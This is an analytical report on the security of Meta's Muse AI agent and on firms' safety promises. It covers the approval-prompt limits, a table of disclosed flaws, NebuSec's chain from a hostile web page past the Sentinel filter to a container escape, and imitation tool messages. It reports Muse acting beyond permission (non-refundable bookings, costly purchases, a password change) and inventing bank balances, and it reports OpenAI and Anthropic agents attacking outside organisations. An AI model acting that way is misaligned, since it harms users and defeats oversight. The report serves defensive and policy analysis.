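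Filters can add to approval fatigue. Suppose that one web page in 100,000 is hostile, and that a filter catches every hostile page but also flags one harmless page in 1,000. If the agent asked the user about each flagged page, she would see about 100 false alarms for every real attack, and would probably stop reading the requests long before the attack arrived. A less sensitive filter would raise fewer false alarms, but would let more attacks through without any approval request.

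A sandbox is a safer way to reduce the number of approval requests. Anthropic reported that its sandbox for Claude Code cut them by 84 percent in its own staff's work. Programmers who see fewer requests might read the ones that remain.

This result supports the makers' case for containment and the case for fixed rules, since the sandbox enforces its limits whether or not anyone is paying attention. But users who get fewer requests may not read them more carefully, and Anthropic's figure measures only the number of requests. A harmful action within the limits now happens without a request. If the sandbox allows the agent to change every file in a project, it can delete the wrong one without asking.

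The shoe buyer may be less tired of approval requests than a programmer, because Muse asks her about emails and purchases, perhaps a few times a week. The requests may also be easier to judge. Most people can see that a bank statement should not go to a stranger, while even an expert can struggle to see what a long computer command will do. Anthropic's 93 percent could therefore make approval look weaker than it would be for ordinary shoppers.

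User approval is less effective against attacks that trigger no request or a reasonable-looking one. In the competition, one assistant marked a deadline email as read, which most products would do without asking. The false rule about deleting a tracking file would trigger a request, but the user might well approve it. The user could check the agent's log of its actions afterwards, but Dziemian and colleagues think such logs are too long and complicated for people to inspect effectively.

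Weak approval is a problem for the makers, who rely on it for Muse's riskiest actions. It is just as serious for the security agencies that would withhold authority from agents, because they also advise having a person approve each action that can't be undone. An approval prompt protects the buyer only if, before she answers, it shows her what is wrong with the action, such as the stranger's address and the name of the attached statement.

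## What has happened when agents were attacked or overstepped

Meta's case for selling Muse depends on the damage staying small when a protection fails. Attack success rates don't measure that damage, because a test usually ends once the agent has done what the attacker wanted. The flaws and mistakes discovered in Muse since the spring of 2026 are better evidence of whether the damage stays small.

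Researchers and Meta's own engineers found most of the flaws, and there is no public sign that criminals used any of them. The known facts are therefore mostly about what an attacker could have accessed rather than actual losses.

| Flaw in Muse | Barrier that failed | What an attacker could reach | Kind of fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login flaw, about four months before launch | Login check on staff test machines | Employees' conversations and access tokens | Ordinary software |
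| Virtual-machine escapes, weeks before launch | Separation between a user's machine and Meta's systems | Confidential Meta databases | Ordinary software |
| Wardle's finding, September | The Mac app's protection of its login token | The user's agent and her linked iPhone | Ordinary software |
| "SEV-2" flaw, September | Unclear | A user's virtual machine, with emails and files | Unclear |
| Imitation tool messages, disclosed in November | The model and its safeguards | Actions that Muse should have refused | Language model |
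| Passcode flaw, disclosed in November | Filter on incoming email | One-time passcodes | Filter |
| NebuSec's chain, November | Browser, container and Sentinel | One user's conversations, memories and credentials | Ordinary software |

Only the imitation messages clearly exploited a weakness in the language model. Better training might have stopped that attack, but it would not have fixed a login check or a Mac app.

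### Two problems before launch

The $300,000 login flaw exposed only Meta's own staff, because Muse had no customers yet. Meta shut down the service, fixed the flaw and stopped trusting requests just because they seemed to come from the same machine. eWEEK points out that Meta has not disclosed how many machines the flaw exposed, what the stolen tokens would have let someone do, or whether it cancelled them. Unless it is cancelled, a copied token can keep working after the flaw is fixed.

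The escapes were potentially much worse, because an attacker who broke out of one virtual machine might reach others. An ordinary Muse user could have exploited at least one of the flaws Koebler reported. According to UNN, internal messages described a "sudden surge" in reports of escapes and a frantic effort to deal with them. The problem reached Mark Zuckerberg. Meta fixed the flaws before the launch, and nobody has reported that an attacker used one.

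A person at Meta told 404 Media that security staff had to produce the fixes without delaying the launch, and that the result was hasty and poorly thought out. The same person said many leading engineers considered a major data breach at Muse "inevitable". This is one anonymous employee's account of what colleagues think, and the prediction has no date, so it can't be proved wrong. 404 Media also saw internal messages and security documents, which support the account of the rush but not the judgment that the fixes were poor. The rush could have happened even if Meta had postponed Muse for months to test it, as Zuckerberg said, because some of the flaws were in Linux code that Meta did not write, and one was related to an exploit that surfaced only in July.

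The warning deserves attention because an attacker who could move from one virtual machine to the next could steal from many users in one operation, whereas a classifier failure may cause one user to lose a document. The comparison with a stolen payment card would no longer hold if an attacker could cross between machines this way.

### The Mac app

On 17 September, nine days after the launch, Meta released a Mac version of Muse that can read local files, messages, notes and calendars with the user's permission. Four days later Patrick Wardle, a security researcher who once worked for America's National Security Agency, disclosed a way to hijack it. Columbus (2026) explains in *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* that malicious software already running in the user's account could capture the token that controls the user's agent, without any special permission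 from the operating system. Wardle demonstrated this by making a hijacked agent report the location of a linked iPhone in Barcelona and start a Bluetooth scan on the phone.

Meta fixed the app within a day, and Wardle confirmed that the fix worked. David Singleton of Meta emphasised that attackers could not use the flaw remotely, because they first had to run software on the victim's Mac. Wardle replied that a remote attacker could do this by tricking the user into pasting a command. No victim has publicly reported an attack.

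Singleton is right that someone with malicious software on her computer is already in trouble. But the flaw made this worse by letting the attacker use Muse's access too, so he could reach her phone as well as her Mac. The protections in Meta's cloud were still intact, but the attacker didn't need to break into the virtual machine or steal the passwords stored there if he could give orders to the agent that used them. An approval prompt might still have stopped a purchase.

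### A flaw that let an attacker into a user's machine

In the same week, Meta was dealing with another report from its bounty programme. An outside researcher had found a way for an attacker to get into a user's virtual machine, according to The Straits Times' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports*. Meta first rated the flaw SEV-2, the third-highest of its five severity levels and a rating it typically uses for incidents with significant impact. By then people had downloaded Muse about 2.8 million times. The article mentions no victims and does not explain how the attacker would have got in.

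This flaw differs from an escape because an attacker who can enter another user's machine has already reached that user's data. After breaking out of his own virtual machine, an attacker would still have to find a way to other people's data. Meta describes the separate machines as the barrier between users, and this flaw suggests that an escape was not the only way past it.

Meta responded in part by adding a clearer safety warning to Muse. A warning might persuade people to connect fewer accounts, which would reduce what they could lose. But it can't help them avoid a fault in Meta's own software, because they can't see it.

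### What Meta disclosed in November

Meta described five of its rewarded findings on 2 November: the login flaw, the imitation messages, the passcode flaw and one flaw in each of its Android and Mac apps. The Android flaw could have let a malicious app on the same phone obtain Muse's credentials, and Meta paid $50,000 for it. Meta paid $1,000 for the Mac flaw, which was separate from Wardle's and would have let an attacker with access to the user's computer run code with Muse's privileges.

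Meta says it has fixed all five. It confirms that a researcher saw employees' real conversations, but eWEEK notes that Meta's account does not establish any breach affecting customers.

eWEEK also mentions an exposure that needed no break-in. Meta paused Muse's sharing feature after sensitive AI conversations became publicly discoverable. This appears to have been a real loss of privacy and not a demonstration, yet eWEEK gives no number of people affected. A classifier that looks for hostile text would have been of little use, since the conversations became public through a feature of the product.

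### One web page against several layers

In November, the security company NebuSec published the best evidence on whether Muse's layers work together. TechRadar's *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* describes the attack, which starts when Muse handles a hostile web page. A flaw in Muse's browser software lets the page run code inside the agent's container. A weakness in the Sentinel, the program that checks outgoing traffic, then lets the attacker send the user's conversations and stored memories to an outside server without asking her.

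NebuSec went further by using flaws in the Linux kernel to escape the container and take full control of the user's virtual machine. This gave the researchers access to the real credentials that Meta hides from the agent. They had also bypassed the Sentinel, so they could send out whatever they liked.

The attack stayed within that user's machine, and NebuSec did not show a way into the computer it ran on or into anyone else's environment. This supports Meta's decision to give each user a separate machine. If all users' agents had shared one machine, the same flaws could have exposed everyone at once.

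The attacker could still have taken the user's conversations and the credentials for her connected accounts. Keeping users on separate virtual machines also doesn't limit how many of them an attacker can steal from one at a time. If one in 10,000 of Muse's ten million users had opened such a page, 1,000 people could have lost everything on their virtual machines.

The attacker could also have changed the information Muse had stored about its user. Meta can repair the browser and the Sentinel for everyone at once, but this would not necessarily restore an altered memory. If the attacker had changed the shoe buyer's delivery address in Muse's memory, Muse might have sent her next pair to him even after the fix.

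NebuSec's result is also a problem for supporters of fixed rules, because a proof that a policy blocks every unauthorised message assumes that the software enforcing the policy works as intended. The Sentinel was supposed to be a checkpoint of this kind, but a mistake in ordinary code let data past it. CaMeL's interpreter would also need to run on an operating system, and a flaw in that system could let an attacker bypass the interpreter.

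Meta fixed all the reported flaws before NebuSec published them, but it has not publicly acknowledged the findings. There are no reports of anyone exploiting the flaws, though El Balad's *ثغرة خطيرة في مساعد ميتا ميوز* says it is unclear whether anybody gained access to a user's data before the fixes. NebuSec developed its Linux exploits with an automated system, so the next researcher or criminal may need less time to find a similar attack.

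### Mistakes that cost Muse's users money

The recorded losses from Muse, Meta's AI agent, are small and involve no attacker. Reuters reviewed more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees described things Muse had done against their wishes. The Straits Times published the investigation as *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*. One employee reported that Muse booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. Others said that Muse invented prices for products they bought, which cost them money.

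Another employee ended up with premium insurance for his dog at $888 a month instead of $200, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Meta alertaron que Muse, el agente de IA, accedió a mensajes y datos sensibles sin que se lo pidieran* (2026). If he had not noticed, the mistake would have cost him an extra $8,256 over a year. Meta's terms of service make users responsible for what the agent does, so the company makes no general promise to refund such losses.

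These cases raise doubts about the approval prompt, which is supposed to appear before every purchase. The prompt may have failed to appear, which would be a fault in Muse. Or the employee may have approved the booking by reflex or given Muse a broader permission than he remembered, which would support the doubts about relying on users' attention. It isn't clear from the published accounts which of these happened.

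Meta calls the cases isolated incidents. It also told Ars Technica that employees test versions of Muse that the public can't use, according to UA.News' *Meta employees reported possible access by Muse AI agent to Signal chats*. The company is right that such testing exists to find problems, and customers might not see failures at the same rate. But Meta's staff probably understand Muse's permissions better than most customers do, and some were still surprised by what it did.

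### Bank balances from nowhere

Muse regularly sent one employee messages about fishing weather, and one of them included the balances of two bank accounts. He had never connected a bank account and feared that Muse was sending him somebody else's data. Other employees received messages about childcare they had not requested and products they had not ordered. Muse offered to contact the seller of a coffee table for one of these employees, then acknowledged that it had used details of a pickup that did not seem to be his.

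Meta says that many of these messages were hallucinations and that it has dealt with the problem. A member of the Muse team gave colleagues a plausible explanation in early November. Meta had instructed Muse to write to users between sessions, and the model appeared to be making up things to write about. Infobae reports that the made-up content tended to involve the most uncomfortable subjects, such as money and security, and included false bitcoin balances.

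If this explanation is right, nobody's balance leaked, and the failure was embarrassing but did little harm. Otherwise, Muse showed one user's finances to another, which the separate virtual machines are meant to prevent. The employee would have seen the same message either way, and Reuters could not establish which had happened. Meta could probably find out by checking whether any other user had those two balances, and an independent auditor could confirm the result.

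Meta's assurances about fixes warrant some caution. In late September, a member of the same team attributed a similar report to a temporary glitch that the company had resolved the same day, but the message about the bank accounts came in November.

### Permissions that reached further than users expected

Muse reminded a Meta employee to answer her sister's message on Signal, although she did not recall giving Muse access to other apps. Reuters worked with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society, to see whether this could happen again. Muse read Signal messages on an Android phone and an Apple laptop, using permissions the user had granted during setup. An iPhone blocked the same request.

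Muse had permission to see the phone's notifications, which contained private messages. This did not involve a prompt injection or a hallucination. Meta says that Muse can use other apps only through permissions that people explicitly grant. That may be true, but someone who allows notifications may not realise that she is also sharing messages from her sister, who has not agreed to share them.

Jason Aten, a columnist for *Inc.* magazine, complained in September that Muse copied 187,000 lines of his messages from his Mac even though he had turned off its full-disk access. In November, Apple changed its operating system, sharply restricting the tools that Muse had used to read Signal on a laptop. Google said it was considering changes to Android. The strongest barrier on the Mac therefore came from Apple, which could limit every agent at once through the operating system, rather than from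 the maker of Muse.

### Attacks and accidents elsewhere

In February, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal found malicious "skills", add-ons that give an OpenClaw agent new abilities, disguised as useful automation tools. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* reports that some contained software for stealing passwords or controlling the victim's computer remotely. The protection that failed was the user's judgement about what to install. Running the agent on a separate machine would expose fewer of the user's files to a malicious skill, but the skill could still misuse any accounts she had connected.

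The same article summarises a report by Mandiant, a security company that Google owns, on real attacks it responded to in March. Criminals stole private AI data and credentials for AI services. Their techniques included prompt injection against programming assistants and against security scanners that used language models. The article does not separate the losses caused by prompt injection from those caused by the group's other methods.

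In one Mandiant test, the testers persuaded a company's code-management assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security exercise, and it copied private code to an account they controlled. No criminal was involved, so the company lost nothing. The company's network rules allowed the copying because they approved all of GitHub, where the testers had their account. A rule that approved only the company's own account could have stopped the copying, even after the assistant had been misled.

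The largest loss with a dollar figure was an accident in which an accounting agent got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive calls to other software in under an hour. The calls ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted the company's business transactions. At roughly $3.33 a call, a $1,000 spending limit would have stopped the agent after about 300 calls, or little more than a minute.

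### When the makers' own agents got out

AI companies have also lost control of their own agents. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks afterwards and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Its agents also reached the online portal of Medicare, the American health insurance programme. The Associated Press wrote that the agents had "probed" government sites, while a UNN headline used the word "infiltrated", so it is unclear whether they got in. OpenAI paused training of its latest models soon after disclosing the incident.

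Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude models had broken into three organisations. According to Anadolu Agency, a malicious software package from one model ran on 15 systems. Anthropic later stopped some outside security tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

These agents were not consumer products, so their failures don't show how often Muse will go wrong. But they show that an agent can harm organisations that never asked it to do anything, as happened to Hugging Face and the three organisations. The agents' makers lost time, which they can measure, while the organisations had to investigate and clean up. The reports give the number of agents and systems, but not how much this work cost.

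### What nobody has counted

Tech Jacks Solutions' *Meta's AI Support Tool Becomes Account Takeover Vector* (2026) reports that flaws in another Meta product, an AI-assisted account recovery tool, exposed more than 20,000 Instagram accounts between about 17 April and 31 May. The cause was faulty identity checks, as on Muse's test machines. The figure comes from a security vendor's automatically generated briefing, and the exposed accounts were not necessarily stolen, so it needs confirmation before anyone uses it to estimate losses.

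There is no public count of Muse users who lost money or private data. The internal posts don't show how common problems were, because nobody outside Meta knows how many employees used Muse, how often they used it, or how many had a problem and didn't mention it. The published losses add up to a few thousand dollars at most, but that total leaves out any losses journalists didn't hear about.

The number of losses could differ greatly from the number reported publicly. Suppose 1,000 Muse users lost money, one in ten traced the loss to the agent, and one in twenty of those told a journalist. Five cases would become public. Under different assumptions, five public cases could mean 20 losses or 20,000.

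Employers may know even less than individual users about what Muse has done. Muse gives each user a record of its actions, but Columbus found no equivalent for companies whose staff connect it to their work email. A company that watches only for new account permissions could also miss an employee giving Muse a key to a business service. If Muse then sent a confidential file to the wrong customer, the employer might see what looked like an ordinary message from the employee.

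Meta has not described 59 of its bounty findings. Many may be trivial, and a company has good reason to withhold details that would help attackers. But Meta could still publish how many users each flaw exposed, whether its records show any misuse, and how far back those records go. A statement that there was "no known abuse" is much stronger evidence if the company kept complete logs and searched them than if it did not check.

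American rules on reporting serious incidents don't require Meta to publish this. If 300 customers each lost $700, the total would be $210,000, too little for investors in a company of Meta's size to notice.

A state investigation may reveal more. On 23 November, Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, announced that he was leading a multi-state inquiry into Muse, after the reports about profiles of users and other people's bank balances. MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026) reports that Meta has 30 days to answer a formal demand for documents. The states will examine whether Meta broke Montana's consumer protection laws by failing to keep Muse safe and secure. The documents that MadRobot lists concern Meta's use of people's data, the profiles Muse may build, its use by minors and its age checks, but don't include a count of the users who lost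 money.

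## How the firms' promises compare with the authority agents hold

Outsiders can't count the losses Muse has caused, but Meta has said a lot about how many people use it and what for. That information is relevant to whether firms, on their own, protect their agents in proportion to the authority they give them. If they do, customers can leave most decisions about protection to the firms; otherwise, someone else has to limit the agents' authority or make the firms pay.

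### Muse's reach

In October, Mark Zuckerberg told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts, according to Veiga (2026), in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*. Fewer people use it regularly. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cited internal figures from a few weeks after the launch, when just over 3 million people gave Muse at least one instruction a week and just over 4 million used it in some way. The Indian Express reported that the research firm Sensor Tower counted 6.6 million downloads and 1.8 million daily users. The download count excludes anyone who uses Muse only through WhatsApp.

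The largest of these numbers may be the most relevant to security. Someone who connected her mailbox in September and then stopped using the app has left her credentials on a machine in Meta's cloud, and an attacker could still use them.

Shopping is the most common use. UNN's *Zuckerberg wants to create a giant online network of AI agents* quotes Zuckerberg as saying that more than a quarter of Muse's users shop with it and that the average purchase exceeds $200. If a quarter of 10 million people each made one $200 purchase, Muse would have handled $500 million. A few expensive flights could raise the average, so the typical purchase may be smaller. Still, an average purchase would exceed the shoe buyer's $120 limit, and many users must be letting Muse spend more than that.

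Meta has also taken Muse to more countries and devices. It launched Muse in Mexico on 5 November with partners such as Walmart and the delivery company Rappi, according to Expansión's *Muse, la IA de Meta, quiere hacer tus compras* (2026). It launched in Britain on 24 November. Neither country is in the European Union, so the EU's new liability rules don't yet help Muse's users there. The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners* reports that the British partners, which include Marks & Spencer and easyJet, let Muse into their apps and make their websites easier for it to navigate. If a shop has no such connection, Muse uses its ordinary website, which is what Amazon objected to.

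On 3 December, Meta began selling a pocket device for Muse in its own shops. The device costs $299 and has two cameras, a mobile connection and a button that reads the owner's fingerprint, according to Meta's *Meet Muse Charm, the First Device Made Just for Your Muse* (2026). The fingerprint reader should stop a thief from giving Muse orders through a stolen device. But if Muse also asks for approval on the device, the owner will have to check a recipient's address and an attachment on a 2-inch screen. CNA's *Meta starts selling $299 Muse Charm AI device* reports that Meta is also testing Muse on its smart glasses.

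Zuckerberg wants to go much further, with billions of Muse agents working together in a network. UNN reports that Meta doesn't charge everyone from the start so that more people will join. He expects the worldwide expansion to take time because of how much computing Muse needs, according to TheWrap's *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip*. A shortage of computers slows the spread of an unproven agent, but only until Meta has built enough data centres, whatever Muse's security is like by then.

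Large companies are also giving agents authority. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40 percent of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling agents, meaning they had gone beyond trials, up from 27 percent a year earlier.

### Why protection has to keep up with growth

More users can make an agent more dangerous even if its software and permissions stay the same. Suppose an attacker spends $C$ on developing an attack that works on a share $s$ of $N$ users and earns him $v$ from each victim. He makes a profit if

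$$N \times s \times v > C$$

Suppose the attack costs $50,000 to develop, works on one user in 10,000 and earns $100 each time. With one million users, the attacker would collect $10,000 and lose money, but with ten million he would collect $100,000 and double his investment. Meta would then have to halve the attack's success rate or double its cost to make it unprofitable again. Larger purchases also make the attack more profitable, because they raise $v$.

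The numbers are invented, and the formula leaves out attackers who don't want money. But it shows why a firm can't assume that protection that was adequate at launch will stay adequate. Between September and December, Meta fixed the flaws that researchers reported and improved its classifiers, so protection did grow. Outsiders can't tell whether it grew as fast as the number of users.

### How Meta decided to release Muse

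In August, Zuckerberg met Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's work on AI models, and Nat Friedman, who runs its AI products. They discussed Instinct, a start-up with 14 employees whose agent was quickly becoming popular. According to The Indian Express, three people with knowledge of the meeting say that Zuckerberg feared Meta would lose its competitive edge and declared Muse ready to release despite the risks. Two of them say that Wang and Friedman knew of safety concerns from recent tests, including a case in which Muse changed a user's password without permission. Meta released Muse on 8 September.

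A Meta spokesman disputed that pressure from Instinct had led Zuckerberg to push for the release. He said Meta was proud of the work and had delayed Muse for several months to get it right.

Both accounts could be largely true. Vishal Shah, Meta's vice-president of AI products, says Meta had a version it could have released in the spring. The company then spent months on Muse's safety features, after an agent in staff tests sometimes disobeyed its users or led them to buy from fraudulent websites. Meta may have held Muse back in April because it wasn't safe enough, and ended the delay in August because a rival had appeared. The spokesman's statement answers the charge that Meta didn't care about safety, but it doesn't explain why the delay ended when it did.

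The password test is worrying because a changed password can lock a user out of her account. But one failure doesn't prove that Muse was unfit for release, and The Indian Express doesn't report how many tests Meta had run or whether engineers had fixed the fault by September. In October, the newspaper judged that the release had benefited Meta, with only a few "safety hiccups", such as Muse giving a user's address to a seller on Facebook Marketplace. The reports of unwanted purchases and of NebuSec's attack didn't come out until November.

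The decision would have been much easier to judge if Meta had written a release standard in advance. For example, it could have announced in April that it would launch Muse once the agent had completed 30,000 varied test tasks without an unauthorised password change. By the arithmetic used earlier for drafts, that result would have put the rate of such mistakes below about one in 10,000. If Meta had then launched without meeting the standard, everyone would have known. Neither account of the August decision mentions such a standard.

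Meta's rivals are also tempted to release agents too early. OpenAI announced its own personal agent, Dots, three weeks after Muse's launch, and investors have since valued Instinct at $10 billion. A firm that delays by a month can lose customers it may never win back, while users bear much of the harm from an early release. Firms do sometimes accept the delay, at least when their own tests have gone badly enough, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

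### What the firms have promised

Besides the money they have pledged, the large firms have made several promises since August. None of those below is legally binding, although data-protection and consumer law already cover some of the same issues.

| Promise | Date | How an outsider could check it | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100 companies call for defenders to get AI tools and help in using them | 27 August | Count the defenders who get access and the flaws they fix | OpenAI pledged subsidised access a week later |
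| Meta will offer a Muse that Meta itself can't look into | 8 September, for "later this year" | Study the published design and the audits | No sign of a launch |
| Anthropic and OpenAI will let outside evaluators work inside the firms | September | Read the evaluators' findings, if they may publish them | Unclear whether any have started |
| OpenAI will add safeguards before it resumes training its latest models | September | Inspect OpenAI's internal records | Unclear, since OpenAI decides when it has done enough |
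| Six firms will have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | 29 September | Read the audits, if the firms publish them | Signed, but unclear how far the firms have carried it out |
| Meta will report on Muse to Britain's data-protection regulator | By 24 November | Read the regulator's conclusions, if it publishes them | Agreed, with results still to come |

Almost every check in the table depends on somebody choosing to publish. Meta's encrypted Muse is the exception, because anyone can see whether it is on sale by 31 December.

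### Encryption that keeps Meta out

Of these promises, the encrypted version could help Muse's users most, because neither a curious employee nor a criminal with an employee's login could read what is on the users' virtual machines.

The encryption might also limit the damage if an attacker escaped from one virtual machine. If it covers data in use as well as data in storage, the attacker would see scrambled text when trying to read the other virtual machines running beside it.

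Sheasha acknowledges that the language model still has to receive some data outside the virtual machine. For example, it has to read an email to summarise it. Meta's promise covers the whole virtual machine, so its engineers must also find a way to keep Meta out of the servers that run the model, or accept that some text is exposed there. The published design should show which option they chose.

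None of this would have helped the employee with the $888 insurance policy.

### Evaluators, auditors and OpenAI's safeguards

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed embedded evaluators in his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic committed to the idea at once, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, according to the news agency ANI. An evaluator who works inside a firm can see failed tests and internal arguments that the firm would never announce. Meta was not part of that pledge. If it had employed an embedded evaluator in August, someone independent might have known about the password test before the launch.

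Amodei's essay is about slowing development of the most powerful models, so the embedded evaluators may pay little attention to everyday mistakes. They could still protect people who never use an agent. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and embedded evaluators could watch that kind of work. But evaluators are much less useful if the firm can end the arrangement or block a report when it dislikes the findings.

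After its agents contacted American government websites, OpenAI promised to resume training only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported. For models that use tools, the obvious safeguard is wider monitoring of how they use them. Better monitoring could also help customers if OpenAI applies it to the agents it sells as well as those in training. However, only OpenAI can see whether the monitoring works, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met its condition for resuming training.

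The White House accord has the most signatories of the pledges about firms' own conduct. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump, who called it morally binding, according to NDTV Profit. It is the only one of these American pledges that commits Meta to outside scrutiny. But an audit of internal controls usually checks whether a company follows its own procedures, and a company can follow weak procedures perfectly. To help Muse's users, the auditor would have to examine the product, for instance by checking how often it acts without required approval; otherwise, the accord will reassure the public more than it protects them.

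### The August letter

Infosecurity Magazine reports that the companies behind the August letter, including OpenAI, warned of a "narrowing window" before attacks that use AI put critical public services at severe risk. They urged the leading AI firms to give defenders responsible access to their models and help them use it, especially in critical infrastructure. OpenAI did this through its Daybreak subsidies, and began a pilot with an American organisation that shares information about threats among thousands of public bodies. The pilot also provides training and direct help, which a small water utility may need more than the model itself.

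By this measure the letter has had more effect than most of the other promises. But it deals with attacks on water systems and banks, not with the authority firms give their own agents.

The letter also suits the firms commercially. The management consultancy BCG surveyed about 300 heads of cybersecurity and found that they prefer to buy security tools with built-in AI from the leading AI laboratories. A utility that learns to find flaws with OpenAI's models this year is likely to pay for those models later. The public may gain too, but the promise would make business sense for OpenAI even if it reduced nobody's risk.

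### What British regulators obtained before the launch

Meta made its newest promise to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data-protection regulator, which can act if Muse breaks the law. The ICO talked to Meta before Muse went on sale in Britain. In the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), its chief executive, Paul Arnold, says Meta has committed to a voluntary scheme that lets the ICO examine the technology, users' experience and feedback as the product develops.

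Arnold also says that users "and the wider public" must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data. The public includes people like the sister whose Signal message Muse read, who had no settings to change. It is far from clear how a person without a Muse account could control the information somebody else's Muse holds about her, and Meta will presumably have to work that out with the regulator.

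The Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law, persuaded Meta to change Muse's terms and conditions before the launch. LBC's *Regulators issue warnings after UK brands sign up to Meta’s AI assistant* quotes the authority's chief executive, Sarah Cardell, as saying that Meta had made the terms fairer after a few weeks of talks. She didn't specify the changes, so it's unclear whether they affect the clause that makes users responsible for what the agent does. She added that the authority now needed to look carefully at how Muse works in practice.

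Meta had already been selling Muse in the United States for eleven weeks. If it could make the terms fairer for British customers in a few weeks, it could presumably have done the same for Americans in September. This is a small piece of evidence that, without outside pressure, Meta doesn't offer all the protection it easily could. Changing a contract takes much less work than rebuilding an agent, so this case doesn't show that regulators could get better engineering as quickly.

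### Promises about how the product works

Meta's boldest promises are about what Muse does now. At launch, for example, Meta claimed that nothing Muse does reaches the internet without the Sentinel's approval. Such promises protect users directly when they are true. Outsiders can also disprove them, as NebuSec did with this one.

For the British launch, Meta repeated that Muse cannot buy anything without the user's approval, although its staff had reported unwanted purchases. According to The Paypers, most of the problems Reuters described are understood to have come from a bug that Meta has since fixed. Meta would make a stronger case by publishing the number of purchases Muse has made without a recorded approval since the fix. That number ought to be zero, and Meta should be able to check it in its logs.

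Privacy promises are harder for a customer to test. Meta says it doesn't share people's conversations with its advertising systems, though it can train its AI models on users' interactions unless they opt out. A shopper who sees an ad for running shoes can't tell whether it came from her conversation with Muse or from a website she visited, so she has to trust Meta. In October, a New Mexico judge ordered the company to pay $25 billion for misleading Facebook users about data privacy. TheWrap reports that the judge found nearly 44 million violations of the state's consumer law. Meta plans to appeal. The case concerned conduct long before Muse, but it is a good reason to want the ICO or an auditor to check Meta's privacy promises.

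### What the makers disclose

Most makers publish far less about their agents' safety than about their abilities. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, in which academic researchers examined 30 leading agents, found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of them and no information about outside testing for 23. An agent without published tests may still be safe, but a customer trying to choose the safest of the 30 would have had little published evidence for comparing them.

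The index came out before Muse. Meta has since disclosed more than most of those makers did, including a long description of Muse's design, tests of the models behind it and five of the flaws that researchers found. Muse's problems are well known partly because of this openness, so it would be unfair to conclude that less open competitors have fewer.

Meta discloses more about how its protections are designed than about how well they work. A description of the Sentinel helps an engineer judge whether the idea is sound. A shopper would learn more from the share of hostile pages that get past all of Muse's protections, or the number of users per million who report an unwanted purchase. Firms have a reason to keep such figures private, because the first to publish a failure rate of 2 percent will look worse than a rival that publishes nothing. A rule that made every firm publish the same figures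 would remove that disadvantage.

### What business customers have in place

A company that gives agents access to its systems can add its own protection, but few have done much so far. In BCG's survey, 41 percent had formal policies for governing AI, and only 23 percent had applied monitoring or logging to agents. Fewer than 20 percent had tools to detect prompt injection, and similarly few managed the accounts of agents and other software the way they manage employees' accounts.

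BCG's 23 percent and McKinsey's 40 percent can't be reliably combined to show how many companies with agents fail to monitor them, because the surveys asked different people and McKinsey's figure covers only very large firms. Some of BCG's respondents may have no agents to monitor. If 40 percent of them had agents, and every company with monitoring was among those, then 58 percent of the companies with agents would be monitoring them. The other two in five would have no record of their own if an agent sent a file to the wrong customer.

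BCG found that companies with more of these controls were far less likely to report serious harm from attacks on their AI systems or from data leaking into AI tools. This may be partly because careful companies are better at security in general. But a company that doesn't monitor its agents will miss some of the harm they do, so the true difference could be larger than BCG measured. BCG advises companies on these risks and benefits when they worry about them, but the link is plausible because a company can hardly stop an agent's mistakes if it never sees them.

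A lack of money doesn't fully explain the gap, since more than 80 percent of the companies in the survey are increasing their security budgets into 2027, although BCG thinks the work is growing faster than the budgets. Keeping a log of what an agent does is among the cheaper controls. Companies have logged employees' access for decades, so a company that runs an agent without a log has given it more freedom than it would give a new employee.

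The shoe buyer has no security department to do this for her. British regulators advise people like her to check an agent's privacy controls, its memory settings and which tasks it can carry out without approval, and to think carefully about what they share. She could do this in fifteen minutes, and it would reduce what she could lose.
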